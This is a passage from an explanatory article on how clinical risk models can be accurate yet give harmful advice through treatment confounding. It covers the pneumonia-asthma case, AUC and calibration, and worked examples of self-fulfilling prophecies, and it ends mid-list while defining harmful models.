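# Interpretable medical AI and the problem of right answers for the wrong reasons

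## How clinical risk models are built, used and judged

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days, from a patient's data. An accurate model can still lead to harmful advice. Suppose one group of acutely ill patients nearly always survives because hospitals send them straight to intensive care. A model built from those hospitals' records will correctly estimate that the group has a low risk of death. If a hospital then uses the model to send low-risk patients home, patients in this group will miss the treatment that made their risk low.

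The best-known case comes from a 1990s pneumonia project in which a history of asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. The project aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Researchers now publish thousands of risk models a year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting checklist for studies of such models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 70% of US hospitals used predictive AI to forecast inpatients' risks or the course of their health.

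### From past records to a probability

Developers start with the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. Each record contains predictors, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and a label, which is the outcome to be predicted (usually 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not). A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit the labels well. In logistic regression, the traditional method, those numbers are weights, typically one for each predictor. A neural network can have millions of them, arranged in layers. In either case, the procedure uses only associations between predictors and labels. A predictor that makes death more likely and a predictor that prompts doctors to prevent death will both shift the estimate, in opposite directions, but the developer cannot tell from the fitting step whether a shift reflects the predictor's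 own effect on the patient or the treatment it prompted.

The developers then test the model on patients. Internal validation uses patients from the same population that supplied the training data, while external validation uses patients from another hospital or period. For example, the developers of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, used data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses that later study as its worked example.

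The choice of label matters because some labels depend on treatment as well as disease. Whether a tumour is malignant is a fact about the disease, settled before treatment begins. Death, however, also depends on what the hospital did. Developers often use it anyway, because hospitals record it reliably and nobody records "severity" directly. Hatton, Atkin and colleagues (2026), in *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia*, note that pneumonia scores most commonly use the risk of death within 30 days to indicate severity. They argue that the decision about where to treat a patient should depend on how much a hospital stay could help or harm that patient, and that a mortality estimate covers only part of this.

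### From a probability to a recommendation

Before staff can act on a probability, someone has to set a threshold above which they take one action and below which they take another. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends a score called CURB65, for example, for adults who come to hospital with pneumonia they caught elsewhere. The patient gets one point each for confusion, raised blood urea nitrogen, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A confused 70-year-old whose other readings are normal scores 2.

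| CURB65 score | Risk of death | What NICE asks doctors to consider (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | under 3% | discharge home, with follow-up in primary care |
| 2 | 3% to 15% | a virtual ward, same-day emergency care, hospital care at home, or admission |
| 3 to 5 | over 15% | admission, with referral to critical care if appropriate |

NICE tells doctors to combine the score with their own judgement and the patient's preferences, but many doctors skip the score altogether. Hatton and colleagues report that staff record CURB65 at the first review for only about a quarter of patients. This is one argument for clinical decision support, which is software that uses a patient's data to give the clinician a risk estimate or a recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't have to remember the score.

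Van Calster, Collins and colleagues argue that the risk threshold for advanced surgery must be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing benefit against harm. Let *p* be the probability that a tumour is malignant, *B* the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman whose tumour is malignant, and *H* the harm of the same surgery to a woman whose tumour is benign. Operating is worthwhile when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *H*, so the break-even threshold is the value of *p* at which *B*/*H* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a threshold of 10% that ratio is 9, which means a surgeon who adopts it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. The ratio is 19 at a threshold of 5% and 1.5 at 40%. When asked about ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

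The direction of the rule can also vary, so a low predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withhold treatment in one setting and give it in another. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, but when a treatment is scarce or burdensome, they may reserve it for patients with a good outlook, as with ventilators during a pandemic. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes both practices.

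### AUC and calibration

Evaluators can use separate measures to check whether a model ranks patients in the right order and whether its probabilities match what happens. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. For example, a model might predict risks of death of 30% and 10% for two patients who died, and 20%, 5% and 2% for three who survived. Of the six possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranks five correctly. It fails only on the pair in which the patient at 10% died and the patient at 20% survived, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the external validation.

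The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk of death and 20 of them die, it is well calibrated at that level; if 40 die, it has underestimated the risk by half. Poor calibration can greatly change how many patients are treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two models of heart disease risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The AUCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for an older model, NICE Framingham, but the older model overestimated risk.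 At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for preventive treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. Yet systematic reviews cited in the same article found that researchers assess calibration far less often than how well a model ranks patients.

A model can also be well calibrated overall but wrong about smaller groups. Suppose that half of those 200 patients faced a 5% risk and the other half 15%. Twenty would still be expected to die, so the model would still appear well calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues consider calibration for every possible combination of predictors a utopian goal.

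Both measures share a deeper limit. An evaluator computes them by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, and those outcomes occurred under whatever treatment doctors gave at the time. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting estimate a risk "under current care". If 5 in 100 members of a group die when nearly all of them go to intensive care, a model that gives each member a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated. It will remain so in the test data, provided that the test hospitals treat the group in the same way. The calculation does not include the group's untreated risk, which is how many would have died without intensive care.

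Researchers can seldom fix this by collecting better data because, as Caruana and colleagues observe, it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care for that purpose. A model's high score on past patients therefore cannot show whether acting on its predictions will help future patients, and van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that the same is true of external validation. Under the checklist by Collins and colleagues, researchers should report, where relevant, the treatments that patients received and how the analysis handled them, but the checklist does not cover how to build or test the model.

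### Confounding

Statisticians call the underlying problem confounding, which occurs when two variables are correlated in the data because a third variable, which the model leaves out, influences both.

Researchers on the PREDICT study in New Zealand used the records of more than 400,000 people to build a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One of the predictors was whether the person took medication to lower blood pressure. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes the medication, and the model gave her a risk of 11%. When they changed only the medication entry to "no", the risk fell to 8%. The likely explanation is that people on the medication had a history of high blood pressure, which led their doctors to prescribe it and also raised their risk of cardiovascular disease. The model had no entry for that history, so the lower figure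 is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication.

The 11% may be a good forecast, since women like her who take the medication may well have heart trouble at about that rate. But it is a mistake to treat the difference between 11% and 8% as the effect of the medication.

Treatment confounding is the distortion that arises when recorded outcomes reflect the care patients received as well as how ill they were. The term is slightly loose. Strictly, a confounder influences both the predictor and the outcome, as the earlier high blood pressure does. In the intensive care example, belonging to the group leads to treatment, which leads to survival, so an epidemiologist would call the treatment a mediator. The danger to the patient is much the same, since in both cases a number that describes past care guides a decision to change that care.

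### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

Could a doctor catch such a mistake by looking inside the model? That depends on the kind of model. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read. CURB65 qualifies easily, and so does a short list of if-then rules. A more flexible kind, which Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, is a sum of plotted terms:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(heart rate) + …

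Each *f* is a curve on a graph. To calculate a patient's risk, one adds the heights of the curves at that patient's values and converts the total into a probability. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over, so anyone can see how much age adds to or subtracts from the total. It is less certain that anyone can take in the complete model, which has 56 such terms, some of them for pairs of predictors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. She treats interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the field.

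A black-box model is one whose calculation is too complex for a person to follow. Large neural networks are the standard example. Rudin also uses the term for formulas that a company keeps secret, even simple ones.

Developers often supplement a black box model with a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a second method produces after training. It may be a heat map laid over an X-ray, or a list of the predictors that counted most for one patient. Rudin distrusts even well-designed explanations. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so one that can't replace it must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that is right for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and nothing shows which patients those are. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may rely on different predictors than the model does. Heat maps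 also show only where in the image the network found its evidence, not how it used that evidence. These arguments don't settle whether an imperfect explanation can help a doctor find errors, which experiments would have to test.

Rudin also notes that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. A doctor who sees a low weight next to a condition knows what the model computes, but must already know that the weight is low because hospitals treat the condition aggressively.

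### Three ways of being right for the wrong reason

An accurate model can mislead its users for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies:

- In treatment confounding, patients did well because of their care, and the model gives a low risk to people who would be in danger without it.
- A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no medical connection to the condition, such as a ruler that happens to lie beside the cancerous moles in a set of photographs.
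- With a stand-in label, developers train the model on something easy to record, such as the cost of a patient's care, and users take its output as a measure of something else, such as how ill the patient is.

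## The pneumonia study behind the example

The story of the asthma rule comes from a 2015 account by Caruana and colleagues, published about twenty years after the events. Two papers from the 1990s describe the project's aim, data and results in more detail, but neither mentions the rule.

### Finding patients to treat at home

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how a doctor who was unsure about a patient would consult a model, ideally one simple enough to work out on paper. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, so reducing admissions would save a great deal of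 money. Patients with mild cases would also be more comfortable at home.

The records came from MediQual, a company that had collected them to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill the patients were. The researchers selected 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals in 23 states, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. Clinical experts then chose 46 variables that they knew or suspected were linked to death, including a history of asthma. The researchers randomly chose 9,847 patients for training and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

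The database had several limitations. It covered only patients admitted to hospital, so it left out those whom doctors had sent home instead. It recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours of the stay, some of which might not have been available when a doctor decided whether to admit the patient. It used the same code, zero, for normal readings and for readings missing from the medical record. It counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died the next day was recorded as a survivor.

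In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues built eight models from these records, including a logistic regression, a neural network and a program that produces if-then rules. They wanted to know how many patients a model could pick out as likely survivors before it started to include people who died. For each model, they selected groups of likely survivors ranging from about 10% to 60% of the test patients and counted the deaths in each group. In the groups containing about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% died, whichever model had selected them. Across all group sizes, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 27,000 patients, and in some comparisons more than 2 million, to reliably distinguish the logistic regression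 from another model.

The rule program gave a yes or no instead of a probability, so Ambrosino and colleagues varied the penalty for each kind of error. When they counted one death in the low-risk group as 30 times as bad as one survivor in the high-risk group, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those died. That 1% death rate was about what the project's clinicians wanted. If those patients would have done equally well at home, a third of the admissions were unnecessary.

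### The assumption about home treatment

The researchers had counted deaths among patients treated in hospital. To recommend home treatment, they had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death under hospital care would also have a very low risk at home without that care, and they knew this was a big assumption.

Ambrosino and colleagues listed this assumption as the first limitation of their study. They also named their two groups "low risk" and "high risk", instead of "outpatient" and "admit", because the model could learn only from deaths in hospital. Cooper and colleagues set the assumption apart from the rest of their text and said that they made it for pragmatic reasons. They rejected the direct test, which would be to admit patients or send them home at random, as unethical because it would probably send home some severely ill people whom doctors would have admitted. They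 suggested instead giving a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model, then comparing their patients with other doctors' patients on how they fared and how many stayed at home.

They also planned to use another set of records, which included people treated at home, to predict each patient's outcome given the place of treatment. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used those records, which covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. But their best model, a neural network, did not take the place of treatment as an input, so it could not compare a patient's risk at home with that patient's risk in hospital, and the researchers made the old assumption again.

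Under that assumption, the network looked very good. It would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had a "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication or an emergency that required intensive care. Doctors had sent home only 280, and five of those also had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that the network could save about $1.5 billion a year if hospital emergency departments across the country followed its advice. However, 132 of the 394 patients had been admitted to hospital, and the researchers acknowledged that they did not know how those people would have fared at home.

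Cooper and colleagues considered the assumption more plausible for patients at such low risk. They also cited a controlled trial of 1,743 patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. The trial is useful evidence, but an average over all its patients could easily miss harm to a small group, such as people with asthma.

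### The asthma rule

In the two papers from the 1990s, asthma appears only in the lists of variables. Both papers print the same two example rules. One predicts survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level, and the other predicts death for patients with very low blood pressure. The full rule sets could still have included an asthma rule, since they contained between 90 and 427 rules, and Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately not emphasised the results because their subject was the method.

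According to Caruana and colleagues, the program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. They regard this as a true pattern in the data and say that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where effective treatment brought their death rate below average.

The logistic regression contained the same pattern, as a negative weight on asthma. The researchers could easily correct this by changing the weight to zero or a positive number. The neural network had no single weight for asthma that they could read or change. The network in the 1997 study had about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues had already remarked that it is difficult to see what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge that the training data lack. The researchers reasoned that if the rule program had learned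 the asthma pattern, the network must have learned it too.

They could think of several ways to repair the network:

- They could retrain it without the asthma patients.
- They could remove asthma from the inputs.
- They could relabel every asthma patient as having died, so that a high predicted risk would stand in for the intensive care these patients had received.

The researchers ruled out the network because they worried about patterns that no rule had revealed, not because of the asthma problem itself. They had discovered that problem only because a different program happened to express it as a readable rule. In their hypothetical example, hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, so the network might give these women a low risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers decided to go forward only with models they could read, even if those were less accurate.

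### The cost in accuracy

How much accuracy the researchers gave up by choosing logistic regression over the neural network depended on the dataset. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but on the 14,199 hospital patients the gap was only about 0.02.

The larger gap seems to come from the 2005 study, in which Cooper and colleagues report an AUC of 0.863 for the network and 0.774 for logistic regression. There are good reasons to doubt that the gap comes from using a model people can understand. The logistic regression scored 0.828 when the researchers trained it on 1,200 patients, but it got worse when they used all 1,601. They suspected that their way of selecting variables was to blame. The rule program scored 0.851 with just 35 rules, and the difference between its score and the network's was not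 statistically significant. On this dataset, then, choosing a readable model would have lowered the AUC by about 0.01.

The asthma rule probably came from the other dataset, since neither the 35 rules nor the logistic regression in the 2005 study used asthma. The 2005 label also gave some protection against treatment confounding. The researchers recorded a dire outcome for patients who went into intensive care with respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock, even if they survived, so successful treatment did not make these patients look low-risk. That protection did not extend to patients who went into intensive care as a precaution.

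### An additive model with pairwise terms

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients and fitted a sum of plotted terms. The full name of this kind of model is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and its equation is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, *β*₀ is the baseline and each *f*ᵢ is the curve for one variable. Each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for two variables, used when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, risk rose with age among patients without cancer but fell with age among those with cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no heat maps.

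The researchers first fitted the best model they could with single-variable curves, using many small decision trees. They then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of variables by how much each would reduce the remaining errors. They kept ten pairs, which together with the 46 single variables gave the model 56 terms. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the data and used the variation between the resulting models to calculate error bars for the curves.

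A patient's total score is the logarithm of the odds of death. A score of 0 means a 50% risk, and a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, close to the average in this dataset. The researchers shifted each curve so that it averaged zero over the training patients, so deleting a term doesn't change their average score.

On the test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, or 0.854 without the pairs. Two black-box methods built from large numbers of decision trees reached 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression reached 0.843. The readable model was the most accurate of the five, although the differences were small. The comparison did not include a neural network, but in the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) describes the new model as equal to the best networks from the 1990s on the same data.

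The model again contained the asthma pattern. The graph for this term has only two values, one for patients with a history of asthma and one for patients without, and the value for patients with asthma was lower. Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert either delete the term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the score.

The other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected the same cause, that these patients received care earlier or more aggressively, and recommended investigating before anyone edited the terms. Nobody on the project had noticed either pattern in the 1990s. It isn't entirely clear what the chest pain term represents. The 1997 list of variables includes "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause, whereas "a history of chest pain" suggests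 an older heart problem.

The graphs also exposed oddities in how the hospitals' data had been coded. The heart rate curve's strange shape led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had coded readings in that range as normal, which left 91% of patients with a recorded heart rate of zero. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. The researchers wondered whether the first jump was related to retirement and the second to doctors treating people over 85 differently, though they thought the second might also be an accident of the model. They needed other evidence to explain the jumps.

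Readers are unlikely to spot an error that changes the size of an effect but not its direction. The asthma term attracted attention because it showed asthma lowering the risk of death. If good treatment had instead halved the effect of some other disease without reversing it, the graph would still show that disease raising the risk, as doctors expect, and nobody would have a reason to question it.

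### What editing a term can repair

Removing asthma from the data before training may achieve nothing, because another of the 46 variables could reveal it. That variable is the number of diseases a patient has. Cooper and colleagues list it after ten diseases, including asthma, and it runs from 0 to 10. If it is the total of those ten, anyone who knows the total and the other nine entries can work out whether the patient has asthma.

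Deleting a variable from a model doesn't always remove its effect. Suppose a logistic regression gives asthma a weight of −0.5, and the developers then delete the asthma variable. Retraining can lower the weight on the number of diseases by 0.5 and raise the weight on each of the other nine diseases by 0.5. The net change is −0.5 for a patient with asthma, and the changes cancel out for any of the other diseases. Every patient gets the same score as before, even though the model no longer has an asthma term.

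This overlap also makes the asthma graph harder to interpret on its own. The model can split the effect of asthma between the asthma term and the term for the number of diseases, and different splits give identical predictions. An expert therefore has to look at both terms to see how the model treats asthma. Wheezing, another of the 46 variables, may also capture some of the effect.

In his slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) argues against deleting suspect variables before training, because developers who do so can no longer see the problem and will find it harder to correct. He advises keeping the variable during training, so that the unwanted pattern gathers there, and editing the term afterwards. This is better than deletion but not a complete solution. According to the slides, an effect can also move between a single-variable curve and the heat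 maps that involve the same variable, so editing one may leave part of the pattern in the other. Caruana described tools for checking the effect of an edit as work in progress.

The other two repairs also have problems. A network retrained without asthma patients would learn nothing about asthma, so it would assign a person with asthma the same risk as anyone else with the same readings. That would be safe only if the hospital never used the network for people with asthma. Relabelling every asthma patient as dead would raise their predicted risk, but the result would no longer be an estimate of anything. Caruana and colleagues call this relabelling an unfortunate confusion of care with death.

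Even a clean edit requires someone to choose the new value. The table below uses invented numbers for a patient with asthma whose other terms and baseline add up to −4.8, in a hospital that sends patients home if their predicted risk is below 1%.

| Value of the asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (as trained) | −5.3 | 0.5% | treat at home |
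| 0 (term deleted) | −4.8 | 0.8% | treat at home |
| +0.5 (term redrawn) | −4.3 | 1.3% | admit |

Deleting the term does not change the recommendation for this patient. The expert has to choose a positive value to protect people with asthma, and whether this patient goes home depends on whether that value is 0.2 or 0.5. The right value depends on how often people with asthma die of pneumonia when they stay at home. The dataset contains no one who stayed at home, so the expert has to base the value on other studies or on judgement.

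Results on the test patients also can't show whether the expert chose well, because those patients received the same care as the training patients. The original negative value will tend to fit their outcomes best, so a correct edit may well make the model look slightly less accurate.

### What the documents support

The documents support a narrower account than the shortened story, in which a neural network learned that asthma protects people and almost deprived patients with asthma of intensive care.

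The study concerned whether to admit patients with pneumonia to hospital or treat them at home. Nobody proposed using the neural network to ration intensive care. A patient sent home because of its prediction would have missed intensive care, but this did not happen because the researchers never used the network on patients.

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern. In 2015 they wrote that it had "certainly" done so, but in the slides two years later Caruana wrote "probably". The inference is reasonable, since the network had access to the same variables and was at least as accurate. The researchers could have tested it by changing the asthma entry for some patients and checking whether the predicted risk fell, but the 2015 paper does not report such a test.

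The explanation about intensive care came from doctors' judgement. In the conference abstract, Caruana describes how the researchers took the rule to their next project meeting, where the doctors said the pattern was probably real. They thought most of these patients had probably been admitted immediately, "or possibly even to the ICU". The 2015 paper states without qualification that such patients usually went directly to intensive care. None of the 46 variables records intensive care, so nobody could have confirmed the explanation from the data used to build the models. Admission to hospital cannot explain the pattern by itself, because everyone in the dataset had been admitted.

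There are at least two other possible explanations. One, which Caruana mentions, is that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, so their treatment starts earlier in the disease. The other is that, if doctors considered asthma dangerous, they may have admitted people with asthma whose pneumonia was fairly mild while sending home others who were just as ill. The asthma patients in hospital would then have been less ill, on average, than the other patients, and fewer would have died even with identical care. The model's other variables would correct for some of this difference, but only as far as they measured how ill each patient was.

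These explanations have different implications for a patient with asthma. If intensive care was keeping these patients alive, sending them home could be fatal. If they did well because they came in early, they might keep some of that advantage at home, provided they still received antibiotics promptly. If doctors were admitting mild cases, some of those patients may have been the low-risk people the project was meant to identify.

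The 2015 paper states that people with asthma have a "much higher risk (if not hospitalized)", but it gives no figure and cites no study. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but the CURB65 score that NICE recommends gives no points for it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without asthma who were treated at home. The records behind the 2005 study included people treated at home and noted who had asthma, but Cooper and colleagues did not report results for people with asthma who were treated at home.

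The asthma term is still correct as a description of what happened in those 78 hospitals. Caruana points out that an insurance company should keep it. The company wants to forecast how many of its customers will die, and customers with asthma will presumably keep receiving prompt and aggressive care. But a hospital that uses the same forecast to decide whom to send home may deprive patients with asthma of that care.

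## How treatment turns an accurate prediction into harmful advice

The insurance company needs to know the risk of death under usual care, while a hospital considering sending a patient home needs to know the risk without hospital care. Records of patients who were all in hospital can be used to estimate the first risk, but they contain no direct evidence about the second.

### Risk under past care and untreated risk

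Let *X* be a patient's recorded features, and let *Y* be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. Each patient has two possible outcomes, *Y*₁ with a given treatment and *Y*₀ without it, but doctors see only one of them. Let π₀(*x*) be the old treatment policy, the proportion of patients with features *x* whom doctors treated at the time.

The risk under past care, which is P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) under the old policy, is then a mixture:

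risk under past care = π₀(*x*) × P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *x*) + (1 − π₀(*x*)) × P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*)

The untreated risk is the probability of death if doctors withhold the treatment:

untreated risk = P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*)

The mixture formula assumes that doctors chose whom to treat based on *x* alone. If they also responded to something not in the records, such as how ill a patient looked, the treated and untreated patients will differ in ways the formula does not account for.

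When doctors treated everyone with features *x*, π₀(*x*) equals 1 and the untreated part of the mixture disappears. Suppose that 1,000 patients with asthma all went to intensive care and 60 of them died. Without that care, 60 might have died, or 250, or 600. The hospital's records would be identical in all three cases, so no test on them could distinguish the cases, and a model trained on them would give these patients a 6% risk in each.

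In *From algorithms to action* (2024), van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues say that an ordinary risk model estimates the chance of an outcome assuming that "we will keep making the same treatment decisions as we always did". If doctors make different decisions because of the model, that assumption no longer holds.

The assumption can also fail when a model moves to another hospital. Dickerman and Hernán (2020), in *Counterfactual prediction is not only for causal inference*, imagine a model that predicts death within five years of a heart failure diagnosis. In a place where most people can get a heart transplant, the most severely ill patients are the most likely to receive one, so the model may associate severe disease with a lower risk of death. The same model will fail badly where few people can get a transplant, because severe disease raises the risk of death there.

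Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, used real records to estimate how far apart the two risks can be. They studied 2,045 patients in the Netherlands who had started dialysis for kidney failure, of whom 749 later received a transplant and 1,470 died. For a 50-year-old, they calculated four different ten-year figures:

| Event within ten years | Estimated probability at age 50 |
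|---|---|
| Death, with transplants as available in those years | 43% |
| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |
| Death, if nobody received a transplant | 59% to 62% |

The last row gives the untreated risk, as a range because it was estimated in four ways. Someone who took the 43% for the risk without a transplant would underestimate that risk by 16 to 19 percentage points. The gap was smaller for a 70-year-old, because fewer patients of that age receive transplants. The researchers used only age and type of dialysis as predictors and warned against using the model on patients, but the example shows how much an estimate can depend on which risk is being predicted.

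The same confusion could affect decisions about statins, which lower cholesterol. According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, NICE guidelines advise doctors to consider statins for anyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10% on the QRISK model. Van Geloven and colleagues note that the developers of one version, QRISK3, excluded people who were already taking statins but ignored statins that people started later. If statins work, the model's estimates are therefore somewhat lower than the risk without treatment. Suppose a man's risk would be 11% without statins, but enough similar men in the data started taking them that only 9% had a heart attack or stroke. The model would put his risk at 9%, below the threshold, and his doctor might not offer him the drug.

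Epidemiologists call this problem treatment drop-in. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out that doctors who use a model to decide who should start treatment implicitly assume its output is the untreated risk, often without being able to tell whether it is. Van Geloven and colleagues examined 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five, the developers had written nothing about how they handled transplants. For another five, they had ended each patient's follow-up at transplant, which is one way to try to estimate the untreated risk, but none explained what this meant for the predicted risks.

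### Sending home patients who look safe

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital admits 10,000 patients with pneumonia. The 1,000 with asthma all go to intensive care, and 6% of them die. Of the other 9,000, 11% die. A model that uses only asthma as a predictor learns these two figures exactly. The hospital then starts sending home anyone with a predicted risk below 8%. That means everyone with asthma goes home, and 25% of them die there.

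| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 1,000 patients with asthma | 60 | 250 |
| Deaths among 9,000 other patients | 990 | 990 |
| All deaths | 1,050 | 1,240 |
| AUC | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The rule causes 190 extra deaths. The model was perfectly calibrated for both groups when the hospital adopted it, so the error was applying the 8% threshold to these patients' risk under past care (6%) instead of their risk without treatment (25%). If the hospital had used the untreated risk, it would have kept these patients under the same threshold.

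For a model like this, the AUC is the average of two proportions, the share of deaths that occurred in the group with the higher predicted risk and the share of survivors who were in the group with the lower predicted risk. This calculation counts a pair as half correct when a patient who died and a patient who survived have the same predicted risk. Before the rule, the proportions were 990/1,050 (94%) and 940/8,950 (11%), giving an AUC of 0.52. Afterwards, they were 990/1,240 (80%) and 750/8,760 (9%), giving an AUC of 0.44.

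An AUC of 0.44 is worse than guessing, and 25% of a group with a predicted risk of 6% have died. Anyone who checked the model after a period of use would see the problem, but only after these patients had died. The hospital would also have to track deaths at home, because records that counted only deaths in hospital, as MediQual's did, would miss these 250 deaths. The AUC of a realistic model would probably fall by less, because its other predictors would still rank most patients correctly.

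### Withholding scarce care from patients with a poor outlook

In a second invented example, an intensive care unit treats two groups of 1,000 patients, and 40% of group A and 20% of group B die. Beds then become scarce, and the hospital denies intensive care to anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 30%. That excludes all of group A, and 70% of them die without intensive care.

The model had ranked group A patients as more likely to die. After the hospital withdrew their care, they died even more often, so the ranking fitted the outcomes better. Deaths rose by 300, and the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.75. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was improving.

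A doctor who read this model would find nothing odd in it either, because the sicker group has the higher predicted risk.

Even if the hospital had to turn somebody away, it would need to know how much each group gains from intensive care in order to choose well. If 25% of group B would die without intensive care, then it saves 30 lives per 100 patients in group A but only 5 per 100 in group B.

| Who receives intensive care | Deaths in group A | Deaths in group B | All deaths | AUC |
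|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 400 | 200 | 600 | 0.62 |
| Group B only (the model's rule) | 700 | 200 | 900 | 0.75 |
| Group A only | 400 | 250 | 650 | 0.59 |

With half the beds, the hospital could have limited the extra deaths to 50 by treating group A. That policy has the lowest AUC of the three. Even the untreated risk would not be enough to decide whom to treat, because a patient can face a high risk without treatment and still gain nothing from being treated. The hospital needs to compare the risks with and without treatment.

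Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example of the same mistake. A cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats only the patients who don't benefit. In practice, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome. The researchers mention this score but do not show that it has harmed anyone.

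### What a change in AUC can reveal

The two invented examples fit a theory that van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out for the simplest case, with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature that divides patients into two groups. Doctors treat a group if its predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. This means they treat high-risk patients if the outcome is bad, such as death, and patients with a good outlook if it is good, such as survival.

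The researchers define two properties of a model used with a threshold:

- It is *harmful* for a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one.
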